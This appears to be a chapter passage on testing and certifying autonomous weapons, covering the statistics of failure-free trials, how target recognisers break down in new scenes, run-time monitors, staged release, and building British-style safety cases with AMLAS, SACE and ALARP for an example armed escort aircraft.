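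A weapon could in principle meet both conditions with nobody supervising it, and could fail both even if it fired only when an operator clicked "approve". The Patriot that hit the Tornado failed the tracking condition. Everyone in the coalition had a reason not to shoot down an aircraft coming home, but the computer responded to its angle of descent. Tracing is harder to judge, because the knowledge and the responsibility lay with different people in the chain. The crew followed the rules, and Central Command cleared them of negligence. Hawley had warned in 1992 that using Patriot's automatic mode as the Army planned would lead to trouble, but he had no authority over how it was used. The officers who did have that authority trusted the machine.

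The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" applies more to people's decisions than to the weapon's behaviour. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise her judgement before launch. In the earlier example, a Harpy-type drone strikes a radar beside a hospital. If the enemy moved the radar there an hour after launch, a commander who had studied the area carefully may well have exercised appropriate judgement. But the drone still fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to the hospital's presence, which would have made her hold fire. The US rule that a weapon must stop or request human input when it cannot keep to its commander's limits narrows this gap between her judgement and the drone's behaviour, but only if her limits cover the hospital and the drone's sensors can detect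 one.

The stricter standard is also harder to apply, because people disagree about which moral reasons are relevant and nobody has a way to measure whether a weapon responds to them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the debate about meaningful human control is too far removed from how learned systems fail, such as by losing accuracy in unfamiliar places. They would decide which weapons need extra scrutiny by how the weapons behave, and give little weight to labels like "human in the loop".

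An official could check both conditions for the example aircraft by putting questions to the programme. To check tracking, she could ask how often the recogniser changes its answer when a launcher in a test picture becomes an ambulance and everything else stays the same. To check tracing, she could ask for the name of the officer who knows that figure for the area where the aircraft will fly and has the power to ground it. The officer can know the figure only if somebody has measured it there or somewhere similar enough.

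## How much can testing show?

Testers could stage encounters on a range with ambulances, launchers and ordinary lorries, and count how often the example aircraft attacks the wrong thing. If it makes no mistakes, the aircraft may be very good or the testers may have been lucky. They can use statistics to calculate how high its true error rate could plausibly be, given that they saw no mistakes.

### What a run of successes establishes

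Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong engagement in one trial. If the trials are independent and $p$ never changes, the probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

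The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A hundred clean trials support a claim that no more than about three engagements in 100 will be wrong. Testers need 2,995 clean trials, or about ten months at ten a day, to support a claim of one in 1,000. They need almost 30,000 clean encounters with ambulances to support the limit of one mistaken ambulance in 10,000.

The test also rejects many aircraft that meet the claim. An aircraft that fails once in 2,000 trials on average has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

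One wrong engagement in the 2,995 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers who plan from the start to allow one failure need 4,742 trials to support the original claim. If they add the extra 1,747 only after seeing a failure, they give the aircraft a second chance to pass. The risk of accepting an aircraft whose true error rate is 1 in 1,000 then rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, so testers should set the rules in advance. They must also leave the aircraft unchanged during the trials, because repairing the fault strictly makes it a different aircraft, and the trial count starts again from zero.

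### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries. The target is not absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft failing at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. That calculation comes from *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), one of two classic treatments of the problem.

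Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six experimental programs and assumed that each further repair would cut the failure rate at the pace already seen. On that assumption, finding the last fault that engineers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

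Littlewood and Strigini also note that armed forces often set lower safety requirements than civil authorities do for similar systems, because protection against an enemy depends on complicated technology. An authority might therefore accept one wrong engagement in 1,000, a rate that testers can hope to check. But 2,995 trials without a wrong engagement would support that rate only if the assumptions behind the formula hold.

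### Why military trials prove less

The trials are seldom independent. Suppose testers make 100 passes at each of 30 sites. Passes at one site share the terrain, the vehicles and often the weather, so a recogniser that succeeds on one pass will probably succeed on the others. A standard correction from survey sampling divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number at each site and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 90.

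An opponent can also change $p$. Suppose the recogniser errs once in 1,000 ordinary encounters, and the opponent finds a disguise that fools it half the time. If the opponent uses the disguise in 2 per cent of encounters, the overall error rate rises to about 11 in 1,000. The range trials accurately measured the error rate when nobody was trying to find such a disguise.

Commanders use equipment in ways that nobody tested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a surveillance aircraft built to navigate by GPS in a minor conflict, which has to work in a major one where the enemy jams GPS. Testers cannot try every set of conditions in advance. The guidebook estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations of weather, terrain, background, threats and friendly forces. A simulator that ran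 one combination a second would take almost 32,000 years to get through a trillion.

Each time engineers retrain a model, testers have to start counting trials again from zero. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that the same training data can produce different models on different training runs. If testers manage 100 trials a day, they need a month to test one version, and engineers who retrain every week will have replaced it four times by then. Unlike a test record, the proof about the altitude floor still holds after retraining. Some systems keep learning in service, and the guidebook describes their test results as only a "snapshot".

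### How target recognisers perform in new conditions

An image-recognition network's accuracy can collapse when the scene changes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks that identify vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground through cloud and darkness. One data set contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes and tested it on the other three, showing it the whole picture, only the vehicle, or only the background. Guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

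| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The network had learned to identify vehicles partly by their surroundings. In new scenes the surroundings misled it, so it did better when Shaya hid them. On an older benchmark of ten military vehicles, another network scored 99.1 per cent with the whole picture and 73.3 per cent with the vehicle blanked out. A larger model trained specifically on radar images relied on the background even more. A test that used familiar scenes would not reveal any of this.

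Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. It averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training images were 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya also trained the network with images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when the network had no images from that angle for any type. The network mostly labelled them as types it had been trained on from that angle. If an air force trains its recogniser on steep-angle images of launchers but not of ambulances, the recogniser could label an ambulance seen from that angle as a launcher.

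Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling an ambulance from a launcher, and a weapons programme would have more training data. But recognisers also perform poorly on an easier task. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a car. The best approached 30 per cent average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. Small objects seen from the air were especially hard to detect. The detectors were trained on civilian pictures, so the result shows how poorly they perform without military training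 data and is little guide to the best that a well-funded programme could do.

Testing in one place can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of detectors that look for landmines from drones and ground robots, found that the detectors changed rank between familiar and new terrain, and it recommends testing in several new places. Weather adds to the problem. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), which tested 18 classes of military vehicle, found that scattered obstructions such as snow and rain hurt recognition much more than a single solid one. Yet two benchmarks for detecting drones contain no bad-weather footage, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026).

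Researchers know less about deliberate deception in the field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that research on attacks relies on benchmarks too simple to represent real operations. Many published attacks also need free access to the model, which an enemy would rarely have. But the committee also found that defences designed against known attacks do not work against new ones, and that making a model more robust often makes it less accurate. Testers may be unable to find some faults that an attacker has planted in a model until the attacker triggers them.

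### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation can run millions of trials. Butler and Finelli showed that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that makes decisions rarely, if each test takes much less time than the interval between real decisions. A weapon's decision to fire is rare in this sense. But a million simulated runs without an error show only that the aircraft works under the conditions the simulator models. If 1 per cent of real encounters involve something the simulator leaves out, the real error rate could be as high as 1 per cent.

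Testers therefore have to measure how much the simulator leaves out. To show at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that it misses something important in no more than one encounter in 1,000, they would need to compare it with 2,995 real encounters and find nothing important missing. The number is the same as before, but these encounters are much cheaper to collect because an unarmed aircraft can record them on ordinary flights. The Department of Defense guidebook warns of a "reality gap" and treats simulation as a complement to live tests. It also recommends simulators that the government owns, so that the developer does not supply both the aircraft and the simulator used to test it.

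Testers can find faults more efficiently by looking for them deliberately than by running random trials. One method, combinatorial testing, covers interactions between conditions. Twenty conditions with four settings each have about a trillion combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. These tests will reveal a fault that appears whenever fog and a low sun occur together, though perhaps not one that also requires snow. Red teams, groups of specialists who act as the enemy, search for ways to fool the system. They need time, access to the model, and the freedom to report bad news.

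A search of this kind can prove that a fault exists, but testers cannot put its results into the $3/n$ formula. Even after a red team fails to fool the recogniser in 500 attempts, another team may succeed at once with a different idea. If a red team does succeed, say 50 times, the error rate in service still depends on how often the enemy will use the same trick.

### Borrowing from earlier evidence

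Bayesian statistics lets testers avoid starting from zero after every change. They express their initial belief about $p$ as a probability distribution and update it with each trial. If they begin by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, they need 2,994 clean trials to be 95 per cent sure that $p$ is below one in 1,000, so the method alone saves almost no trials. Using earlier evidence can reduce that number. For example, if the previous version completed 5,000 clean trials and testers count each as a fifth of a new one, they need only 1,994 more.

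Everything then depends on the "fifth". Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance. If its last ten products all met their targets and the buyer had no opinion beforehand, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

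Confidence from expert judgement needs similar care. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that the aircraft errs less than once in 1,000 trials has made no claim about the other 1 per cent. At worst, the aircraft then errs every time, and the probability of a wrong engagement in the next trial is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011,$$

or 11 times the claimed rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study this kind of worst-case reasoning. It seems harsh, but Strigini has grounds for caution. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, described expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates as "so often wrong", and did not blame dishonesty.

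### Monitoring and staged release

Since testers cannot cover every condition, engineers can add a monitor that makes the aircraft hold fire when an input looks unlike the recogniser's training data. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It will flag 18 unfamiliar vehicles and 49 familiar ones, and miss two unfamiliar ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how the recogniser classifies those two. Testing the monitor has the same limit as testing the recogniser, because testers can show it only the unfamiliar things they have thought of. An enemy might also trigger the monitor to protect real launchers.

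A known change of conditions is easier to handle. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a check for laser-based object detection. Engineers choose a confidence threshold that meets an error limit in one condition, such as clear weather, then estimate the error rate at the same threshold in another, such as fog. They conclude that the limit holds, that it does not, or that the data are inconclusive. A cautious authority would allow a weapon to operate only if they conclude that the limit holds.

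Staged release uses each period of limited service as a test for the next. The example aircraft might first fly unarmed while its recogniser labels vehicles, and analysts would later establish what the vehicles were. Twenty aircraft each passing 50 vehicles a day would collect 1,000 labels daily, although many would come from the same roads, so they would not all be independent. The aircraft could then carry weapons over open sea, and only later over land. This approach needs a way to learn the truth about each case, a rule for when to stop, and a reliable way to return to the previous version.

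Each stage should also be short compared with the experience behind it. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of another $t$ hours without failure, after $t_0$ clean hours, as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of one in the next 1,000. An authority that wants a 95 per cent chance of no failure could approve only another 53 hours. Good evidence from other sources would justify longer stages, but doubling the exposure each time is risky.

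### What official guidance requires

In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the Air Force tested AI largely by "ad hoc" methods and had no standard, repeatable process. The committee recommended appointing a senior official with authority over AI testing, setting up a red team, and continuing to test systems after they enter service.

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 addresses part of this criticism. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, and to include examples unlike the training data. This matters because developers could otherwise keep submitting new versions until one passed by chance. If they submit 20 retrained versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and test each on 2,995 fresh trials, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. Reusing the same test data would be worse, because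 developers could tune the model to them. Under the manual, testers also get access to training data and models, and must detect when the data a system receives in service drift away from its training data.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers the example aircraft's recogniser, which learned from labelled pictures. A flight controller that learned by trial and error, like the dogfighting network in the simulated X-62A, would not be covered. The September 2025 guidebook is broader and recommends run-time assurance, red teams and continued testing, but its recommendations are not binding.

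DOT&E, the operational test office that issued the manual, also insists on pairing digital models with live data, but the defense secretary ordered the office's reorganisation in May 2025. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.

### Is the battlefield the best test?

Some officials would rely more on how systems perform in war. Project Agincourt, which the Pentagon began in September 2026 to speed up its adoption of autonomous systems, links funding to results. In a letter that MeriTalk quotes, Owen West and Max Strasiser write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it ends. They promise that no system will be "declared ready on paper".

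There is a good case against relying on range tests alone. In combat there is no gap between test conditions and real ones, and the enemy's deceptions are real. The think tank CNAS (2025) observes that technical measures of a system's performance may not reflect how well it performs in operations. The Patriot shootings of 2003 exposed a weakness that years of training against ballistic missiles had hidden, but they killed three airmen.

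Combat records are poor at counting wrong engagements. If an aircraft mistakes an ambulance for a launcher on a test range, the testers will know. After a strike behind enemy lines, often nobody inspects the wreck, and the aircraft's own report will list a destroyed launcher. Suppose a system completes 300 engagements with no recorded mistake. If every mistake came to light, the upper bound on its rate of wrong engagements would be about 1 per cent. It would be about 2 per cent if only half did, and about 10 per cent if one in ten did. Strike records also omit launchers that the aircraft wrongly spared, unless someone looks for them.

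The record also covers only one war. A recogniser that performed well over snow-covered fields may fail in a desert city, as Shaya's results suggest, and the next enemy will have studied this war. Commanders cannot learn from experience how often an aircraft will cross a nuclear-armed state's border, because the first crossing may be the disaster they wanted to prevent. Combat data are most useful for correcting testers' earlier estimates, provided that someone independent of the unit and the supplier investigates a random sample of strikes, including apparent successes.

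## How is a safety case for an autonomous weapon built?

An authority deciding whether the example aircraft may fly armed would have a proof about the altitude floor, counts from a test range and records of how commanders performed in exercises. None of these alone shows that the aircraft is acceptably safe. A safety case connects the evidence to that conclusion and states the conditions under which it holds. The method developed in British industry, and British military regulators have published detailed rules for applying it to aircraft.

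### From nuclear power to military aircraft

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). In most other industries, regulators wrote specific rules after specific accidents and struggled to keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and left operators to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but hazardous industries increasingly used them to show that they complied.

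In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring safety cases offshore. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes Cullen's description of a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". Convincing the regulator comes second, because the people who run the equipment know most about how it can go wrong. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible, without robust evidence that it works.

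The Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of its safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, in 1991. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes the January 2005 revision, which stopped prescribing particular processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. The current edition, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), changed every "should" to "shall".

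The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register except some categories of remotely piloted aircraft (*RA 1205*). An armed escort would almost certainly need one. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for their own part, which works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military conditions vary much more, so the Authority wants one case covering the machine, its people and its surroundings, with one owner at a time. During development, the owner is the official responsible for the programme. Before service flying puts anyone at risk, ownership passes to an operating duty holder, a senior officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life. Test flying has a separate case. For the escort, that case could rely on an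 empty range and hand-picked crews, which the service case could not assume.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

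The Military Aviation Authority illustrates this with the claim that an aircraft's crew is competent. The argument splits this into smaller claims: the crew members have qualified, they have practised recently, and examiners test them from time to time. Logbooks are evidence of recent practice. But a logbook that nobody checks proves little, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors inspect the logbooks every month. Similarly, a case for the example aircraft would need evidence that commanders study the area before a mission, not just a document telling them to.

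Large safety cases are hard to follow as prose, so engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim goes at the top, and arrows run down through smaller claims to the evidence.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The aircraft will not fly into the ground |
| Strategy (how the argument proceeds) | Parallelogram | Show that a mechanism keeps it above the floor whatever the flight controller commands |
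| Context | Box with rounded ends | All flight except take-off and landing |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The altimeter is never wrong by more than ten metres |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | The proof, and measurements of real pull-ups |
| Undeveloped goal | Small diamond under the rectangle | Take-off and landing, which nobody has argued yet |

A diagram like this can show gaps in an argument, but it cannot fix them. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint and thinks a whiteboard would be enough. It prefers a case that operators and maintainers worked out together to one produced by a single expert in diagramming software.

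### When is a risk low enough?

British defence policy requires every identified risk to life to be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers shorten to ALARP. The Ministry of Defence's standard describes three levels of risk:

- If a risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date standards and good practice is enough.
- If a risk is tolerable only when ALARP, the owner must also keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
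- If a risk is intolerable, the owner must reduce it whatever the cost.

Suppose the example aircraft's fleet will fly 10,000 missions in its lifetime, and the case predicts one attack on a protected object in that time, killing five people. Collecting more training pictures would halve the risk and cost £5 million, or £2 million for each life saved, which few people would call grossly disproportionate. If the same improvement cost £5 billion, the duty holder could reasonably refuse. But this comparison addresses only the ALARP half of the test. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, and the Military Aviation Authority leaves the duty holder to judge whether it is.

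The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) suggests that AI replacing a human decision might have to perform at least as well overall as the arrangement it replaces. The duty holder could require the example aircraft to attack ambulances no more often than crewed aircraft do, which is a reasonable standard if somebody has measured the crewed rate. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI systems are compared with people or machines that nobody formally certified, which weakens the argument.

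### Building the case for a learned component

The Ministry of Defence's standard accepts that engineers may be unable to trace requirements into machine-learning software, and asks for an alternative argument. Researchers at the University of York have developed the best-known way to construct one, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The Military Aviation Authority lists it among the guidance that applicants can use. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of argument to go with it. For the example aircraft's target recogniser, they would run roughly as follows:

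1. **Scoping.** Engineers state what the component does and which hazards it can contribute to. The recogniser can contribute to an attack on an ambulance, but not to a collision with the ground.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the aircraft's safety requirements into measurable ones for the component. In a York example about a satellite that detects wildfires, the system had to find 95 per cent of the fires it photographed and locate each to within 200 metres. The recogniser might have to mislabel no more than one protected object in 100, at stated distances and in stated amounts of haze.
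3. **Data.** They justify the pictures used for training and testing. A collection with 10,000 launchers and 50 ambulances would be unbalanced, and one with no ambulances under netting would be incomplete.
4. **Learning.** They justify how they trained the network, including which mistakes they penalised most.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished network against its requirements, using pictures that the developers have not seen.
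6. **Deployment.** They show that the network still meets its requirements inside the aircraft, with the real camera and computer, and that the rest of the system copes when it errs.

Habli and colleagues give a medical example of what the learning stage can achieve. They describe a network that learned to recommend doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose are dangerous. Clinicians made them in 3 per cent of cases, but the network at first recommended them in 35 per cent. The researchers penalised such changes during training and gave the network information about the previous dose, and the figure fell to 8 per cent. Developers would still need to justify the remaining gap between the network and the clinicians. For the recogniser, they could similarly penalise labelling an ambulance as a launcher much more heavily than the reverse.

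Verification needs similar care, because a single accuracy figure can hide how networks compare under different conditions. In another of the York examples, researchers gradually added haze to test pictures and found that the most accurate network in light haze was not the most accurate in thick haze.

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, judge that AMLAS is still evolving and is not yet suitable for the most demanding levels of assurance. Careful work at every stage can show that the recogniser meets a limit of one error in 100, but it does not make a limit of one in a million any easier to demonstrate.

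### Building the case for the whole aircraft

Even an excellent recogniser can be part of a dangerous aircraft. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), deals with the complete system in its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues describe eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design develops:

1. **Operating context.** They define where and how the system will work, and check the definition. The same robot has different hazards in a care home and in a factory.
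2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They look for hazards one scenario at a time, because a complex environment has too many to analyse at once. STPA is one way to find them. A scenario for the example aircraft might be that an ambulance pulls up beside a launcher after the commander has approved an attack.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They describe how the system is meant to stay safe in ordinary conditions, in difficult ones and after failures. The example aircraft might hold fire and climb whenever it loses its radio link.
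4. **Safety requirements.** They make the concept precise enough to test, for instance by requiring an abort order to reach the missile within two seconds.
5. **Design.** They divide the requirements among the components and use AMLAS for the learned ones.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They work upwards from each component and ask what happens if it fails, including what happens if the recogniser gives a wrong label. If the safe operating concept has no answer, they revise it.
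7. **Operation out of context.** They show that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions, where handing control to a person may be impracticable or unethical.
8. **Verification.** They gather evidence from tests, simulation and analysis that the system meets all its requirements.

The top-level claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. One branch of the argument covers operation inside the intended context, and another covers operation outside it. In civil use, the second branch deals mostly with chance events, such as a sudden storm. An enemy will try to push a weapon out of its intended conditions, so a military case needs much more evidence for that branch.

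### What UL 4600 and the BIG argument add

The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published the standard UL 4600 in 2020, mainly with driverless cars in mind. It also requires a safety case, and includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes. The developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. McDermid and colleagues note that UL 4600 is meant for use in many fields, but that standards of this kind generally set goals and describe assessment methods only in broad terms. A weapons programme could use the lists to look for gaps, but would have to add entries for decoys, jamming and surrendering soldiers.

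UL 4600 also introduces safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show whether a particular claim is still true. If the case for the example aircraft assumes that the backup controller takes over no more than once in ten flights, a count of takeovers would be an indicator. If the count exceeded that rate, the owner would learn before anyone was hurt which claim had failed.

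Habli and colleagues' BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") combines the York methods in a larger structure. A SACE argument about the system sits above an AMLAS argument about each purpose-built component. A separate module covers general-purpose models (such as the large language models behind chatbots), which developers train without a particular system in mind. The example aircraft would need that module if a language model turned its commander's spoken orders into tasks.

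Habli and colleagues place an ethical argument above all of these. Its central claim is that benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected, and it rules out arrangements in which one group bears risk and gains nothing. A hospital robot can meet this condition, but an armed aircraft probably can't, because civilians on the enemy's side of the border risk being attacked by mistake and get no benefit from it. A weapons programme could still use the structure, but it would have to replace the claim about fair distribution with one that can hold in war, such as that commanders take every feasible precaution to spare civilians.

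### A case for the example aircraft

The top claim might be that the aircraft is acceptably safe to escort one crewed fighter and, with its commander's approval, to attack missile launchers under these operating conditions:

- The mission takes place in daylight, with visibility of at least 20 kilometres.
- The area is thinly populated, and analysts have surveyed it within the past day.
- The targets are launchers of two named types.
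- The enemy may jam satellite navigation for up to 20 minutes.
- The radio link is working when the aircraft releases a weapon. Otherwise it holds fire.

Each of the three main hazards has its own branch.

| Hazard | Argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | Run-time assurance replaces any command that would take the aircraft through its floor | The proof, measured pull-ups, altimeter tests, verification of the monitor and backup controller |
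| Leaving the permitted area | The same mechanism turns the aircraft before it reaches the border | The proof, allowances for wind and navigation error, trials under jamming, an approved ranking of limits |
| Engaging a protected object | The recogniser seldom errs, limits on use keep the aircraft away from most such objects, and the commander catches most remaining errors | Range tests, surveys of the area, tests of the release circuit, exercises with commanders |

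The ground branch looks strongest because a theorem supports it, but each of the theorem's assumptions becomes a claim that needs evidence. Flight tests have to show that the loaded aircraft can pull up as hard as the model predicts. The case also has to show that the monitor and the autopilot calculate the aircraft's weight independently. Take-off and landing, which the floor does not cover, need separate evidence.

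This branch closely follows the Military Aviation Authority's advice on early uses of machine learning in aircraft. The Authority recommends models that stay fixed after training, and safety monitors that engineers build by traditional methods to bound the system's behaviour.

The border branch relies on the same proof but depends more on navigation. If the aircraft's estimate of its position drifts by 1.5 kilometres an hour, 20 minutes of jamming adds half a kilometre to the margin it needs. The branch also needs a signed political decision on whether the border or the ground takes priority.

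### The protected-object branch in numbers

Suppose a protected object is present in a tenth of missions. The recogniser labels it as a launcher in a hundredth of those, and the aircraft then asks to attack it. The commander misses a tenth of such errors and approves. The probability of a wrong attack in one mission is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. If the commander instead misses eight out of ten errors, it is

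$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.0008,$$

or 8 in 10,000. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one wrong attack rises from about 10 per cent to about 55 per cent, although the aircraft is exactly the same.

An analyst can find out which claim matters most by asking how wrong each figure might plausibly be. Suppose surveys of the area suggest that protected objects could be present twice as often as assumed. Suppose also that the recogniser made six errors in 600 independent encounters on the range, which gives an estimated error rate of 1 per cent and a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2 per cent.

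| Claim | Figure in the case | Plausible worst figure | Wrong attacks per 10,000 missions if only this figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected object is seldom present | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| The recogniser seldom mislabels one | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| The commander catches most errors | 0.1 missed | 0.8 missed | 8 |

In the multiplication, the recogniser contributes most, since it cuts the risk a hundredfold and the commander cuts it only tenfold. But the case depends most on the claim about the commander, because her figure has the weakest evidence and the widest range. (The recogniser's range is narrow only while the aircraft stays in conditions like those on the test range.)

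Her figure is hard to measure because it must cover only the pictures the recogniser gets wrong. An exercise might show that she misidentifies a tenth of all ambulance pictures when she works alone. But the pictures the recogniser gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her too, since haze and netting hide an ambulance from both. Suppose seven in eight of the recogniser's errors come from haze or netting, and she misses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. She then misses 80 per cent of the recogniser's errors. Automation bias could produce a similar figure even when the pictures are clear.

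Waiting for real errors would take too long. Testers would have to see her catch 29 in a row to support a claim that she misses no more than a tenth of them. On these figures the recogniser makes one error in every 1,000 missions, so that would take about 29,000 missions. Testers can instead insert errors into exercises, provided that the recogniser really makes such errors and she doesn't know when to expect them.

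A better response is to make the case depend less on the commander. Her check is an administrative control, a category that includes procedures people carry out. The Ministry of Defence ranks such controls fourth, after eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous and using engineering controls. If the aircraft's permitted area excludes the main roads, a protected object might be present in only a fiftieth of missions. Even if she misses eight errors in ten, the result is then 1.6 in 10,000. Sending her a second picture from a different sensor would also help, because netting that disguises an object on camera may not disguise it on radar.

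The standard also asks contractors for diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. The multiplication above is especially vulnerable to such an error because it is valid only if each figure holds in the circumstances that the earlier figures describe. If ambulances are most common on smoky days, all three figures get worse together.

### The Cranfield research

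British practice divides a safety case's top claim in two. Equipment authorities show that the machine is safe to operate, and training authorities and commanders show that people are operating it safely. Cars are regulated in a similar way, with a roadworthiness test for the vehicle and a driving licence for the driver. Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and colleagues at Cranfield University studied whether this division works for lethal autonomous weapons.

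In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that the two existing safety claims, one about equipment and one about the people who operate it, cannot cover an autonomous system. Training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate training data, and equipment authorities cannot certify a learned model by their usual software methods. They propose adding a third claim, that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". The existing two would remain, because an autonomous ship still has ordinary machinery and still needs trained people for maintenance and emergencies.

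To support the claim, engineers would examine eight layers, ranging from individual computations to the effect on communities where the system is used. The layers in between include software architecture, training data and the operating environment. The process begins before the navy buys anything and includes a decision on whether to continue. A system would at first receive only interim accreditation for a particular environment. It would earn full accreditation by consistently performing safely, and could lose it at any time.

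The proposal is right that nobody in the older arrangement is clearly responsible for the recogniser's training pictures. Granting full accreditation on the basis of good performance is harder to defend. If the authority's limit is one wrong attack in 10,000 missions, it needs about 30,000 missions without a wrong attack to show that the system meets the limit. A fleet of 20 aircraft, each flying one mission a day, would take four years to complete them, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

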